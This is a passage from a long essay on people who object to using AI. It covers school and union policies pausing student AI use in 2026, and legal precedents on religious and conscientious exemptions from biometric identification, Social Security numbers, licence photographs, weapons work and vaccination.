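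*Fulton* makes it legally risky for a public body to let its staff make exceptions out of kindness, because a court may then treat religious objectors as entitled to one. An office that refuses everybody keeps the protection of *Smith*, so lawyers who want to avoid lawsuits could advise an agency against making any exceptions. A legislature could remove that incentive by writing the right to a caseworker into law, but objectors would have to persuade a majority to vote for it.

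## Deciding together whether AI is used at all

Objectors who need a majority's support even to get an exemption could ask for more than an exemption. People in the fourth camp want the public, or the people who work in an institution or depend on it, to decide whether it should use AI. Under Brian Barry's argument, an institution may require AI whenever it has a good reason. The fourth camp wants parents, teachers and workers to help decide what counts as a good reason.

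Supporters of collective decisions mainly argue that many of the harms objectors name are shared. Suppose a school replaces a weekly session with a teacher with an AI tutor, and excuses one girl because her mother objects. The teacher has still lost the work, the data centres still use the electricity, and the other pupils still learn fractions from a machine. The girl may even be worse off than before, because the session her mother wanted no longer exists. The exemption keeps the family from taking part in the harm but does almost nothing to reduce it.

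The argument suits some objectors better than others. Erin Maus and David Durman both cited environmental damage, which depends on how much AI everyone uses. A family that keeps the Gur rule mainly needs its own children not to talk to AI, which an exemption would achieve with far less effort than a campaign for a ban.

### The call for a five-year pause

On 16 April 2026 Fairplay, an American nonprofit that opposes marketing to children, called for a five-year pause on generative AI products that pupils use themselves, from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school. According to Fairplay's *Pause GenAI in PreK-12 Schools for 5 Years, Orgs and Experts Say* (2026), 120 organisations and 142 experts from the United States and Canada signed the statement.

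The signatories' list of harms overlaps heavily with the grounds objectors give. In Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026), they argue that AI products weaken children's reasoning, undermine teachers' professional judgement and use large amounts of energy and water. They also complain that some schools refused parents' requests to opt out or retaliated against the parents, though their evidence is a news report about school laptops.

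Their most important factual claim is that pupils who study with a chatbot think they are doing better but score worse on tests than pupils without one, even if it is programmed to withhold answers. Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, describes the research as mixed. Some studies found that personal AI tutors improve learning, while others linked AI-assisted essay writing to weaker critical thinking. The mixed evidence is a reason to test tools before children depend on them, but it does not show that every AI tutor does harm.

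The signatories would let a product into schools only if it met five requirements. For example, it would have to improve learning without doing pupils' thinking for them, and schools could never use it in place of teachers. It would also have to demonstrate "absolute safety", and a school that took this literally would never end the pause. The campaigners want a permanent ban on any product that fails safety testing during the pause, according to Fortune (2026). Emily Cherkin, one of the statement's writers, compares AI to an untested drug that no children's hospital would prescribe. Her comparison is a good argument for testing but a poor one for absolute safety, because regulators approve drugs with known side effects when the benefits are large enough.

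Fairplay's *Model Moratorium on Generative AI Products in School* (2026) is a policy that a district could adopt almost as written. Schools would have three months to stop using generative AI products in teaching. They would have to switch off AI features in other software, or withdraw the software if they could not. Spelling checkers and older adaptive learning programs could stay, as could most tools that only staff use. Pupils could use generative AI if a disability plan, the law or a healthcare provider required it. An administrator could approve it in writing where a defined curriculum objective "cannot be met" without it. This last exception resembles Guy Curtis's distinction between a learning outcome and a tool. The policy expires after five years unless the district extends it.

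### New York City and Los Angeles

New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a shorter moratorium on 2 September 2026. It lasts for the 2026–27 school year and covers children from 2-K (classes for two-year-olds) to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 pupils or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). These children may not use any school software that has generative AI for pupils. Companion chatbots, which simulate friendship, are banned in every grade.

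High schools may use some AI. Up to 50,000 students can join one of five pilots, with no more than five classes in each school. One tool, Quill, supports close reading for up to 15 minutes a week, and another, Edia, coaches students through mathematics problems for up to 20 minutes a week. Every high school student must take two 45-minute lessons about how AI works and its risks. Students of any age may keep the assistive technology in their disability plans, and the city makes exceptions for students learning English and for career courses such as computer science.

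Mamdani said children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own". Education Week (2026) quotes him contrasting AI companies, whose purpose is profit, with schools, whose purpose is their students. Robert Jackson, a state senator who praised the policy, said there is "something sacred in the struggle to understand". The Lakewood rabbis made a similar argument about studying the Torah, but Jackson was defending a rule for all children, whether or not they are religious.

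New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* allows staff to use AI to plan lessons but not to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide on pupils' placement, promotion or graduation. A seventh-grader therefore does not operate AI at school, learn from an AI tutor or receive marks from AI. She may still encounter its output, for instance in a worksheet that AI helped her teacher write. She is more fully protected than Durman is by his exemption, and her parents did not have to explain their beliefs to anyone. A tenth-grader whose class joins a pilot has less protection. The city promises to tell families about the pilots, but its published guidance includes no way to opt out.

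The Los Angeles school district's moratorium on student AI use covers every grade for the 2026–27 school year, but only on district-owned devices. Teachers may still use AI, and officials had no policy yet on pupils' own devices (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Before the moratorium, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved tools after completing lessons in digital citizenship (Merod, 2026, *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*).

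For the camp that wants people to decide together, it matters how officials made these decisions. In Los Angeles, senior administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, citing the school board's unanimous vote in June to limit screen time. Board members learned of it at a committee meeting on 2 September, as did parents who had come to ask for one. Nick Melvoin, a board member, did not oppose the policy but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board". The public arguably had more say in New York. Voters had elected Mamdani the year before, the district consulted families in the spring, and a coalition that includes students, parents and teachers will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027. In both cities, the decisions followed campaigns by parents, teachers and other residents (Merod, 2026, *A summer of AI bans in schools*).

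Public decisions can also change quickly. The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York's followed in January 2023, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). By May 2023 New York's then-chancellor was ready to "embrace" it, and by August the Los Angeles superintendent was considering a more permissive policy. A family whose convictions had not changed would have lost the protection of either ban within about a year.

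Suppliers also limit what a district can decide. According to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026), Google announced in November 2026 that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI, and the Los Angeles school district was reviewing the announcement. A district that refuses would have to find another search engine for its pupils.

Candidates for Chicago's school board have also been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union, wants a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, according to Education Week (2026). California teachers want a statewide pause until they have had training and the state has stronger privacy protections, according to the CalMatters opinion piece *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026). Lower Merion, which seven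 families are suing for an individual opt-out, responded to similar worries about school devices by setting limits for everyone.

### Bargaining over AI at work

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which represents 117,000 educators, wants a moratorium on student-facing generative AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* gives local branches three sample resolutions for school committees, the local boards that run the state's schools. One imposes a moratorium on student-facing AI, another combines a moratorium with rules for approving and using AI, and the third contains only the rules. The toolkit also includes sample contract language, with separate versions for schoolteachers, support staff, university faculty and other university employees.

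A union branch can start by asking its employer which AI programs it uses, what work they do, what data they collect and which employees do related work. It can then demand to bargain. The union in Somerville wants an immediate pause on all generative AI, and on AI that acts by itself, until the two sides agree on contract terms and policies for pupils. It argues that AI is a mandatory subject of bargaining, meaning the employer must negotiate over it. This matters because districts have usually treated the choice of technology as a decision for management alone.

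The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, has won its writers a right to refuse to use AI. Under the contract it negotiated with Hollywood companies in 2023, a company "can't require the writer to use AI software", according to WGA's *Know Your Rights*. The 2026 contract keeps this protection. It lasts four years, according to Ulaby (2026), in *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union*.

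If a producer on a series under this contract tells a writer to draft a scene with a chatbot, the writer can refuse without giving a reason, so nobody tests whether her belief is sincere or religious. The company also cannot argue undue hardship, because it gave up the power to require AI when it signed. Other writers may still use a chatbot if the company consents.

Under the clause, the producer may still give her an AI-generated script to revise, provided he tells her where it came from. She is then paid as its first writer. Someone who objects to working on such a script would have to turn down the job. Her protection from operating AI is therefore similar to Durman's, but it comes from a contract that covers all her colleagues.

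LEO-GLAM, a union of librarians, archivists and curators at the University of Michigan, has a more broadly worded clause in its 2025–29 contract. It leaves the appropriate use of AI in their work "at the discretion of the Employees", according to a toolkit from the AFT (2026). Like the WGA's clause, it would protect both members who refuse AI on principle and members who find it useful.

Most objectors have no such contract, and unions do not always get what they ask for. CFT (2024), a report by the California Federation of Teachers' AI task force, lists a right to refuse AI without reprisals among the union's bargaining aims. Teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, asked their district not to cut jobs, hours or pay because of AI, but had to settle for a promise not to eliminate staff as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting it. The district can still leave posts empty when people retire.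 The teachers also won a say in choosing new tools, and the district may not discipline a teacher solely on the basis of AI-generated data, according to AFT's *Bargaining for the future*. But the terms the AFT describes include no right to refuse, and the St. Paul union's president, Leah VanDassor, complained that teachers had to enter spelling-test results into an AI tool that groups their pupils.

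Some agreements allow AI and regulate its use. In November 2026 the AFT and its New York City branch announced a legally binding agreement with the AI company Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency, which AFT (2026) expects to apply in thousands of schools. When the two unions reached a similar agreement with Microsoft, Josh Golin, director of Fairplay, praised its privacy terms but said it avoided "the most important question of all", whether schools should use student-facing AI (Fairplay). People in the fourth camp would agree with him, since better privacy terms do little for a conscientious objector.

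### When other people want the tools

A ban overrides families and workers who want AI. Suppose an eleven-year-old boy reads badly but has no disability plan, and an AI tutor has helped him more than anything else his school has tried. New York's moratorium takes the tutor away. His mother can reasonably complain, as objectors do, that officials have imposed other people's convictions on her child. She may also have a moral reason for wanting the tool, like Nugent's humanist who thinks it wrong not to use AI where it helps. An exemption for families who object would have let her son keep the tutor.

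There may be many parents like her. In the National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026), 63% said teaching students to use AI effectively should be a focus for their child's school next year, and 62% said working out how AI could support learning should be one. About one in eight thought schools should avoid AI entirely. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Walker that technology can help teachers adapt lessons for pupils with special needs and those learning English. Education experts and students in Los Angeles had mixed views of the restrictions there, according to LAist's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026).

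Defenders of a ban can reply that the two mothers are not in the same position. The boy can use an AI tutor at home, whereas a girl whose school requires one cannot avoid it without leaving the school. Schools also routinely make choices for everyone, and no parent has a right to a particular textbook or reading scheme. The poll is weaker evidence than it looks, because a parent who wants her teenager to learn about AI may not want AI to teach her six-year-old. New York's compulsory lessons for high school students would teach the teenager about AI without requiring the six-year-old to be taught by it.

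The reply about home use is less convincing when a family cannot pay for a good tutor or has no adult free to supervise. Wealthier children might keep using AI after school while the boy falls further behind. The city's exceptions help only pupils whose needs fit a category.

The case for a ban is strongest when individual choice would destroy what objectors want to keep. A school that can afford either a teacher or an AI tutor for its weekly session cannot give each family its preference, so someone must decide for all of them. The case for a ban is weaker when people can make different choices side by side. The WGA's clause, for example, lets one television writer use a chatbot while another writes by hand. Somerville's demand for a pause on all use would also stop teachers who willingly use AI to save time on paperwork. VanDassor said her members in St. Paul were "fine with that" sort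 of help.

People who want AI use decided collectively must also accept that the decision may go against them. If a school board consults everyone and then votes for AI tutors, a family that believes using them is wrong still needs an exemption or a human alternative. High school students in New York who object to a pilot tool are already in that position.

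## What counts as taking part: evidence from biometric identification

Anyone who refuses AI has to decide what counts as taking part in it. David Durman's exemption excuses him from using AI himself but not from working with colleagues who do. The film worker wanted no part in any project that contained AI-generated images. An institution that wants to respect such objections has to decide which kinds of involvement they can cover. Judges have dealt with similar disputes for decades, over hand scanners, identity numbers and photographs on driving licences.

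### The miner and the hand scanner

Beverly Butcher joined Consol Energy in 1975 and worked at its Robinson Run coal mine in West Virginia from 1977. He was also an ordained minister and the associate pastor of an evangelical church. *Mining company doomed in resurrected 'mark of the beast' lawsuit*, an article by the law firm Burr & Forman, describes how his job came into conflict with his faith in the summer of 2012, when the company installed a hand scanner to track attendance. Each miner had to scan his right hand at the start and end of a shift, and the system matched the shape of the hand to his personnel number. Until then, shift foremen had recorded the hours.

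Butcher told the company in a letter that the scanner was "a device leading up to that time", meaning the time when the mark of the beast would appear, and that using it would lead him to serve the Antichrist. He did not think the scanner itself would leave a mark on him. According to JD Supra's *The Devil Is in the Biometric Scanner*, he offered to report his hours to a supervisor or punch a time clock. The company replied with a letter from the scanner's manufacturer, which argued that Butcher could safely scan his left hand because the Book of Revelation associates the mark only with the right hand or forehead.

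Meanwhile, the company let two miners with injured hands type their personnel numbers on a keypad. The July 2012 email approving this also included the line "Let's make our religious objector use his left hand." A company witness later agreed that giving Butcher the keypad would have cost nothing. Under company rules, a fourth missed scan would lead to suspension with intent to discharge. Butcher asked for a few days to pray about it, refused to scan either hand, and retired under protest.

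The EEOC sued on his behalf. According to the EEOC's *Court Awards Over Half Million Dollars Against Consol Energy/Consolidation Coal* (2015), a unanimous jury awarded him $150,000 in January 2015. The judge added $436,860.74 for lost pay and benefits, bringing the total to nearly $587,000, and barred the company for three years from refusing religious accommodations over its hand scanners.

Consol tried to overturn the verdict by arguing that Butcher had admitted the scanner would not give him the mark. The EEOC answered that a believer may object to the first step of a process without waiting for the last, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Defends Mark of the Beast Ruling*. The appeals court agreed that the objection counted. Fisher Phillips' *Mark of the Beast Workplace Concerns Lead to Half Million Dollar Verdict* quotes the court as saying it was "not Consol's place as an employer,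 nor ours as a court" to question whether Butcher had understood the Bible correctly.

This helps people who object to AI because of what it may lead to. An employee who believes that chatbots are preparing people to worship machines does not have to show that drafting an email with one is an act of worship. But Butcher had an easy case, because the Fourth Circuit could rely in *EEOC v. Consol Energy, Inc* (2017) on the company's refusal to give him an arrangement it had already given other employees. Evan Peña, an employment lawyer, told HR Dive that juries would look at the same thing in an AI case. If a company lets some staff avoid AI for reasons other than religion and those staff do their jobs well, the company will struggle to justify refusing a believer.

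Butcher's request was also narrow. He asked only that he not scan his own hand, and Consol could have gone on scanning everyone else's.

### A number the state already had

Stephen Roy and Karen Miller refused to get a Social Security number for their two-year-old daughter, Little Bird of the Snow, and Pennsylvania cut off her cash and medical benefits. Roy, a Native American of Abenaki descent, had come to believe that technology was "robbing the spirit of man" and that a unique number would stop his daughter from attaining spiritual power. The trial judge suggested deriving a number from the sound of her name, but Roy said it would still identify her uniquely.

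On the last day of the trial, an official discovered that the girl already had a Social Security number. Her father, Roy, then testified that her spirit would suffer only if someone used it. By the time the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Bowen v. Roy* (1986), the family wanted the government to stop using the number and to give their daughter benefits without requiring them to supply it.

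Eight of the nine justices rejected the first demand, because citizens cannot dictate how the government keeps its records. Chief Justice Warren Burger recognised in a footnote that Roy's religion might not accept a distinction between his conduct and the government's. But he held that judges must take their frame of reference from the Constitution, not a believer's faith.

The justices split over the second demand. Burger, with Justices Lewis Powell and William Rehnquist, would have let the government require the parents to supply the number. They thought a uniform condition on a benefit was far less intrusive than a criminal penalty, and that such a condition only had to be a reasonable way to promote a legitimate public interest. The food stamp programme alone served 20 million people, and a check using Social Security numbers had found 9,000 people receiving duplicate welfare payments.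 Burger also thought a government could treat all applicants alike so that officials would not have to judge whether each objection was genuine.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall, would have required the government to show that exempting the girl would do real harm. The trial court had found only four reported cases of religious objections to supplying a number. O'Connor doubted that criminals would exploit an exemption, since such a rare request would draw attention to them. Harry Blackmun agreed with her on this point, and Byron White would have ruled for the family on both demands.

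Five justices therefore sided with the parents on whether they had to supply the number, but the Court did not rule on that question. Blackmun wanted the lower court to check first whether there was still a dispute, and John Paul Stevens declined to decide the question because it seemed pointless when the government already had the number. Four years later, in *Smith*, the Court adopted a rule much closer to Burger's view. Objectors can therefore now use the five votes mainly against federal agencies, which the Religious Freedom Restoration Act holds to a test like O'Connor's.

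According to the government's brief in *Roy*, an official could sign the form for a Social Security number if an applicant refused to sign it on religious grounds. Similarly, a benefits office could have a clerk speak to its AI agent on behalf of a woman who follows the Gur rule. This might satisfy her, because the rule forbids her to converse with AI. An official's signature would not have satisfied Roy and Miller, who objected to the government's use of the number.

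### Photographs on driving licences

Frances Quaring needed to drive because she managed a herd of cattle, helped her husband run a thousand-acre farm in Nebraska, and kept books for a business ten miles away. But the state put a photograph on every ordinary driving licence, and she believed that the Second Commandment, which prohibits making a "likeness" of anything in creation, forbade her to be photographed. She owned no television or wedding photographs, and blacked out the pictures on food packaging. The Pentecostal congregation she worshipped with did not share her belief.

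In *Quaring v. Peterson* (1984), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit ordered Nebraska to give Quaring a driving licence without a photograph. The state had argued that police officers needed to identify drivers instantly, that shops relied on licences when customers paid by cheque, and that clerks at 95 testing centres could not assess religious claims. The judges replied that the state already issued several kinds of permit without photographs, including learner's permits. They also expected few requests, because few people could show, as she could, that they kept no pictures at all.

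Judge George Fagg dissented. He thought the exempt permits were too limited to compare with a full licence, and that roadside officers would lose the certainty a photograph gives. In *Jensen v. Quaring* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court divided equally, with Justice Powell not taking part, which left the decision in place but set no national precedent. According to the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Slabaugh* (1988), a trial judge in the same region applied the *Quaring* test to another religious objector and found that the government's interest in public safety justified taking his photograph.

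The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against a similar objection in *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009). The Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold property in common. Many of them read the Second Commandment as Quaring did. Alberta had offered driver's licences without photographs to religious objectors since 1974, and about 450 people held one, 56% of them Hutterites. In 2003 the province ended the exemption and began putting every driver's photograph in a facial recognition database.

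The province offered members of the Wilson Colony either a licence with a photograph, sealed in an envelope, or a licence with no photograph on it. Both options required the province to take their picture for its database. The colony refused because its members believed the sin was in having their picture taken. They proposed licences issued without taking a photograph and marked "Not to be used for identification purposes".

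Alberta's offers resembled Consol's suggestion that Butcher use his left hand. Both institutions tried to remove the part of the requirement that they thought a believer should object to, but kept the part that the believers did object to. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Driver's License and Identification Card Image* (2014) contains a similar compromise. Religious objectors could apply for a variance, and one way to qualify was to let the state keep the photograph in its records. This would help a driver who objects to displaying her picture but not a Hutterite who objects to posing for it.

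Alberta won by four votes to three. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin explained that the software checked that a person renewing a licence matched the picture on file, and searched the whole database to make sure that a new applicant did not already hold a licence under another name. If a licence had no picture on file, a thief could take over the holder's identity without the software detecting it. She accepted that the Hutterites would lose money and some of their self-sufficiency without their licences, but thought they could pay others to drive them and so still had a real choice about following their religion.

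Justice Rosalie Abella, in dissent, pointed out that the exemption had lasted 29 years with no evidence of harm to the licensing system. More than 700,000 people in Alberta had no licence and so were missing from the database anyway. Adding about 250 Hutterites would hardly reduce identity theft, but the rule threatened the colonies' way of life.

Abella's argument about numbers is persuasive, but the 29 years are weaker evidence than she suggested, because for nearly all that time there was no database that a missing picture could weaken. An official who checks faces by eye can treat one driver differently without affecting how he checks the next, but software that searches a collection of records works less well when some are missing. An institution that adopts this kind of AI therefore has a new reason to refuse exemptions. Whether that reason is good enough depends on how much worse the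 system becomes, and exempting 250 drivers would probably have made very little difference.

The American court asked whether exempting Quaring would defeat the state's aims, whereas the Canadian majority asked whether Alberta could justify the rule as a whole, and held that the province did not also have to show that it had accommodated the colony. Koshan (2009), in *Security Trumps Freedom of Religion for Hutterite Drivers*, criticised the majority for finding no duty to accommodate. An institution asked to excuse a handful of people from an AI system will find it much easier to defend the system in general than its application to them.

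### Airport scans and India's identity number

The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at American airports, uses cameras to compare travellers' faces with the photographs on their identity documents. Its policy in 2025 was that anyone could decline, for any reason, and have an officer already at the checkpoint make the comparison instead. Border control is stricter. A federal rule that took effect on 26 December 2025 allows officers to photograph all foreign nationals entering or leaving the country, while American citizens can ask for a manual check of their passport.

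The security policy suits a traveller who objects to a machine recognising her face, but it would do little for Quaring, because the officer still needs a photograph to look at. A human alternative removes the AI but may still involve something else that an objector refuses.

India's Supreme Court considered a much larger scheme in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2018). Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number linked to a person's fingerprints and iris scans, and more than a billion people have one. The challengers argued mainly that the scheme violated privacy. By four votes to one, the judges let the government require Aadhaar for welfare benefits and tax returns, but struck down requirements to link it to bank accounts and mobile phones, along with a provision that let private companies demand it.

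The Indian judges thus limited what the scheme could be used for, but did not exempt particular people. Someone who believed the scans were wrong could open a bank account without explaining himself, but he could not collect subsidised food. People who depend on the state, as Roy's family did, have the least choice under such an arrangement.

### Complicity and the tank turrets

Butcher, Quaring and the Hutterites each refused a particular act they believed God had forbidden. Butcher thought scanning his hand would be "a showing of allegiance to the Antichrist", in the words of the appeals court quoted by JD Supra. Objections like these are relatively easy to accommodate, because an institution can identify the act and replace it. Objections based on complicity are harder, because the wrong is something other people do, and the objector has to decide how much help is too much.

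Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness, worked in an Indiana foundry that made sheet steel for industry. When it closed, his employer moved him to a department that made turrets for tanks. Every other department also made weapons, so he asked to be laid off, and when the company refused, he quit. Indiana denied him unemployment benefits. In *Thomas v. Review Board* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this violated his right to the free exercise of religion.

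Indiana's judges had found Thomas's position inconsistent because he said he could in good conscience work for a company that made the steel for tanks. He reasoned that he would not be "a direct party" to what its customers did with the steel. Another Jehovah's Witness at the factory saw nothing wrong with making turrets. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that "Thomas drew a line" and that it was not for judges to call that line unreasonable. He also did not need to explain his position with great precision or agree with other members of his church.

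Catholic moral theology has a more systematic way of drawing such lines. It separates *formal* cooperation, in which a person helps a wrongdoer and shares his aim, from *material* cooperation, in which she helps without sharing it. Suppose a war is unjust. A man who makes turrets because he wants the invasion to succeed cooperates formally, which is always wrong. If he makes them only for the wages, he cooperates materially, which is sometimes permissible, depending on how serious the wrong is, how close his work comes to it, whether it would happen without him, and how good a reason he has to keep working. Making a turret is close to the fighting, while rolling steel that might become a turret or a refrigerator is remote. Thomas, who was not a Catholic, drew his line in much the same place.

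The same scheme can distinguish the objections the film worker might have. If generating images with AI is wrong, a colleague who types the prompt does wrong directly. An editor who cuts the images into the film gives close material help, and an accountant who pays the studio's bills gives remote help. The editor has a much stronger moral case for refusing than the accountant, even if the editor disapproves of the images and needs the job.

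This reasoning gives less support to people who refuse AI because of its electricity use or its effect on jobs. One employee's chatbot queries contribute very little to a harm that would continue without her, so a Catholic applying the traditional test would probably conclude that the employee may use the chatbot to keep her job. An objector can reasonably reply that millions of tiny contributions cause the harm and that someone has to stop first, though this argument equally supports the fourth camp's collective limits.

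A court would not require any of this from the employee. Since *Thomas*, judges accept the believer's own account of how much help is too much, provided it is honest and religious. The practical limits on an objection are the burden of accommodating it and the rule in *Roy* that citizens cannot direct the government's own conduct.

### The four kinds of contact

The precedents most clearly support people who refuse to operate an AI tool. A manager who tells the marketing writer to use a chatbot is asking her to do something herself, as Consol asked Butcher to scan his hand. She may object even if the step looks harmless to everyone else. James Paul, the Ogletree Deakins lawyer, gave HR Dive the example of an employee who objects to an AI-powered search engine. The employer could let that employee use a conventional tool or a reference book instead. The marketing writer could still lose if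 working without the chatbot would cost the business too much, a problem Butcher did not face because his keypad was free.

Receiving a service from AI often involves an act too. The woman who follows the Gur rule would have to talk to the AI agent to get unemployment benefits, just as Roy and Miller had to supply a number before their daughter could receive benefits. *Quaring* also supports her claim, because the court treated the loss of an important benefit as a burden on religion even though nobody had forced Quaring to pose for a camera. But both cases were decided before *Smith*, so a state agency could probably refuse her an exception now unless it already made exceptions for other applicants, as Nebraska did with its learner's permits.

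AI can judge people with or without their taking part. A job applicant who must answer questions on camera for software to score is taking part in her own assessment, and she has a good argument under *Consol* for an ordinary interview. A man who files a paper claim for benefits that the agency then evaluates with software is in Roy's position, because he does nothing except apply. The agency's choice of software seems comparable to its choice of filing cabinet, even if he believes that a machine's judgement degrades him.

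The law therefore protects him least where the religious argument may be strongest, since Pope Leo's warning applies best to people whom AI judges. The eight justices in *Roy* relied on the government being the one that used the Social Security number, not on how much the number mattered, and that reasoning seems to cover a recommendation from AI too. One could argue that *Roy* should not extend this far, because a Social Security number only identifies a claimant, whereas a recommendation may decide whether the claimant eats. The man's constitutional claim would almost certainly fail, so he would need a statute or a policy that offers everyone a human decision.

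Results vary most for objections to working with AI's output. A claimant who receives a letter that AI drafted cannot object to how the agency wrote it, for the same reason. The film worker has a better claim, because his employer wants him to handle the images himself. Under *Thomas*, it would not matter that another member of his faith is happy to edit such images, or that he cannot say exactly whether an automatic enhancement tool counts as AI. His employer can ask him to explain which tasks he refuses, and could assign him to projects without AI images if it has enough of them. If it puts AI images in every film, an exemption might leave him with no work. He would have much less support if he also objected to anyone uploading his finished work to an AI platform, since he would be trying to control what his employer and its clients do with it.

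A worker on Nathaniel Glasser's assembly line may sincerely believe that tightening a bolt on an AI-made part makes her complicit, and a court would not rule that the link is too remote. She would still almost certainly lose on undue hardship, because her employer would have to rebuild the line or pay her to do nothing.

*Thomas* suggests that she could still get unemployment benefits. Thomas won them, though not a different job, when his employer had only weapons work left. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that his work had been acceptable to him until conditions changed, which is also true of someone who joined the assembly line before AI was introduced. Indiana's law granted benefits to people who left work for "good cause", and Burger later explained in *Roy* that a state which judges individual reasons in this way needs a compelling justification for rejecting a religious one. If her state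 has a similar rule, she has a good claim to benefits while she looks for a job that her conscience allows.

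## Whose objection qualifies: evidence from vaccination

A worker who leaves an assembly line because of its AI-made parts and then claims unemployment benefits has to show an official that the law recognises her reason and that she sincerely holds it. Parents who refuse vaccines for their children have had to do the same since the nineteenth century. Governments have asked them to convince a magistrate, sign a form or belong to a church. The numbers who applied under each rule are some of the best evidence about how such rules work.

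### Britain's conscience clause

Britain made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in 1853, and parents who refused faced repeated fines and the threat of prison. The Vaccination Act of 1898 excused a parent who, within four months of the birth, satisfied two magistrates that he conscientiously believed vaccination would harm the child's health. He did not need a religious reason. A father who would have accepted a safer vaccine could qualify, although he would not be a conscientious objector in the strict sense.

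Members of Parliament argued about the word "satisfies" in the debate of 20 July 1898 (Hansard, *House Of Commons*). One member proposed that parents should only have to swear a declaration, because magistrates in neighbouring districts would otherwise apply different standards. The Solicitor General replied that for every conscientious objector there were ten parents who were merely careless. He feared that anti-vaccination campaigners would take these parents to a magistrate to swear whatever the law required. He wanted "a little conversation" between the magistrates and each applicant, but gave no example when a member asked for one. The government kept the test despite an objection from the member for Northampton, who said only five or six per cent of people there had been vaccinated and asked how anyone could "look into another man's mind".

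Parents obtained 203,413 exemption certificates in 1898, but only 32,341 in 1899 and 39,839 in 1900 (Hansard, 1902). The conscience clause also covered children already born, so many of the first certificates probably went to families who had been refusing for years. *Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907* (Durbach, 2002) cites official returns in which objectors accounted for 3.5% of births in 1899. Successful vaccinations rose from about 500,000 in 1898 to 669,000 in 1899. The Act also sent vaccinators to families' homes, which may explain the rise, but the clause did not cause vaccination to collapse.

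Magistrates applied different standards, as critics had predicted. In 1907 an MP complained that the Lambeth police court had refused a certificate to Edmund Green of Peckham, although Green had stated his conscientious belief (Hansard, 1907). Nobody knows how often this happened, because the minister responsible had no figures for refusals. Most applicants were working-class and many were women. Durbach describes a national argument over who was entitled to claim a conscience. Sir Frederick Banbury, an MP who favoured vaccination, thought mothers unsuitable as objectors because they would be tempted to avoid the trouble of nursing a child with a sore arm.

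Parliament dropped the test in 1907. Under the new law, a parent only had to make a formal declaration, which spared applicants "the necessity of convincing the justices", as the Home Secretary put it in Hansard (1908). The number of certificates rose from 57,675 in 1907 to 162,799 in 1908 and 190,689 in 1909, and the exemption rate eventually reached a quarter of all births.

Parents' convictions can hardly have changed that much in two years. Some of the new applicants must have been sincere people whom the magistrates had turned away or frightened off. Others were probably the careless parents the Solicitor General had worried about, who found it easier to sign a paper than to have the baby vaccinated. The figures cannot show how many of each there were. If an employer stopped questioning staff who object to AI and requests tripled, the increase alone would not prove most of the new objectors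 were lying.

### What counts as a belief

The 1898 Act specified the belief a parent had to hold. Most modern laws protect religion or belief in general, so courts have to decide what qualifies.

American courts developed their broadest definition of a qualifying objection in cases about the military draft. Congress had exempted men who opposed all war because of "religious training and belief", which it defined by reference to a Supreme Being. Daniel Seeger would not say whether he believed in God, but he was devoted to goodness and virtue for their own sake. In *United States v. Seeger* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a sincere belief qualifies if its place in a person's life is "parallel to that filled by the orthodox belief in God". Elliott Welsh struck out the word "religious" on his application. In *Welsh v. United States* (1970), four justices said that the law covered him because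 it protected people whose consciences "would give them no rest or peace" if they took part in war. A fifth justice voted for Welsh because he thought Congress could not favour religious objectors over others. The four would still have excluded men whose objections rested solely on "policy, pragmatism, or expediency".

An engineer who refuses to use a chatbot because of the electricity it consumes could meet the *Welsh* standard if she would feel real guilt about using it. Whether an objection about jobs qualifies depends on the reason behind it. A copywriter who thinks it wrong to help destroy other people's livelihoods has a moral objection. If he thinks mass unemployment would be bad for the economy, his objection is one of policy, and if he is worried about his own job, it is one of expediency. Many people who refuse AI probably hold all three views at once. They could still qualify,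 because *Welsh* excludes only objections that rest solely on policy or expediency.

*Seeger* and *Welsh* interpreted a draft law, however, and judges have often been stricter elsewhere. In *Fallon v. Mercy Catholic Medical Center* (2017), a hospital worker refused a flu vaccine because he thought it might harm his body and believed that harming his own body was wrong. A federal appeals court held that this was not a religious belief under Title VII, because it was a single conviction about health and not part of a wider system of teachings. An engineer whose only relevant conviction concerns data centres could lose in the same way, whereas David Durman could point to humanism as a whole. The Constitution protects secular objectors even less. In *Yoder*, the Supreme Court remarked that the Constitution's protection of religion would not have covered the Amish if they had rejected modern society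 as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, because their claim would have been philosophical and personal.

British law is more generous to environmentalists. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that it had made him redundant because of his beliefs about climate change. He had given up flying and renovated his house to cut its emissions. In *Grainger v. Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that such a belief could qualify for protection, and set five conditions:

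- The person must genuinely hold the belief.
- It must be a belief, not an opinion based on the information currently available.
- It must concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour.
- It must have a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.
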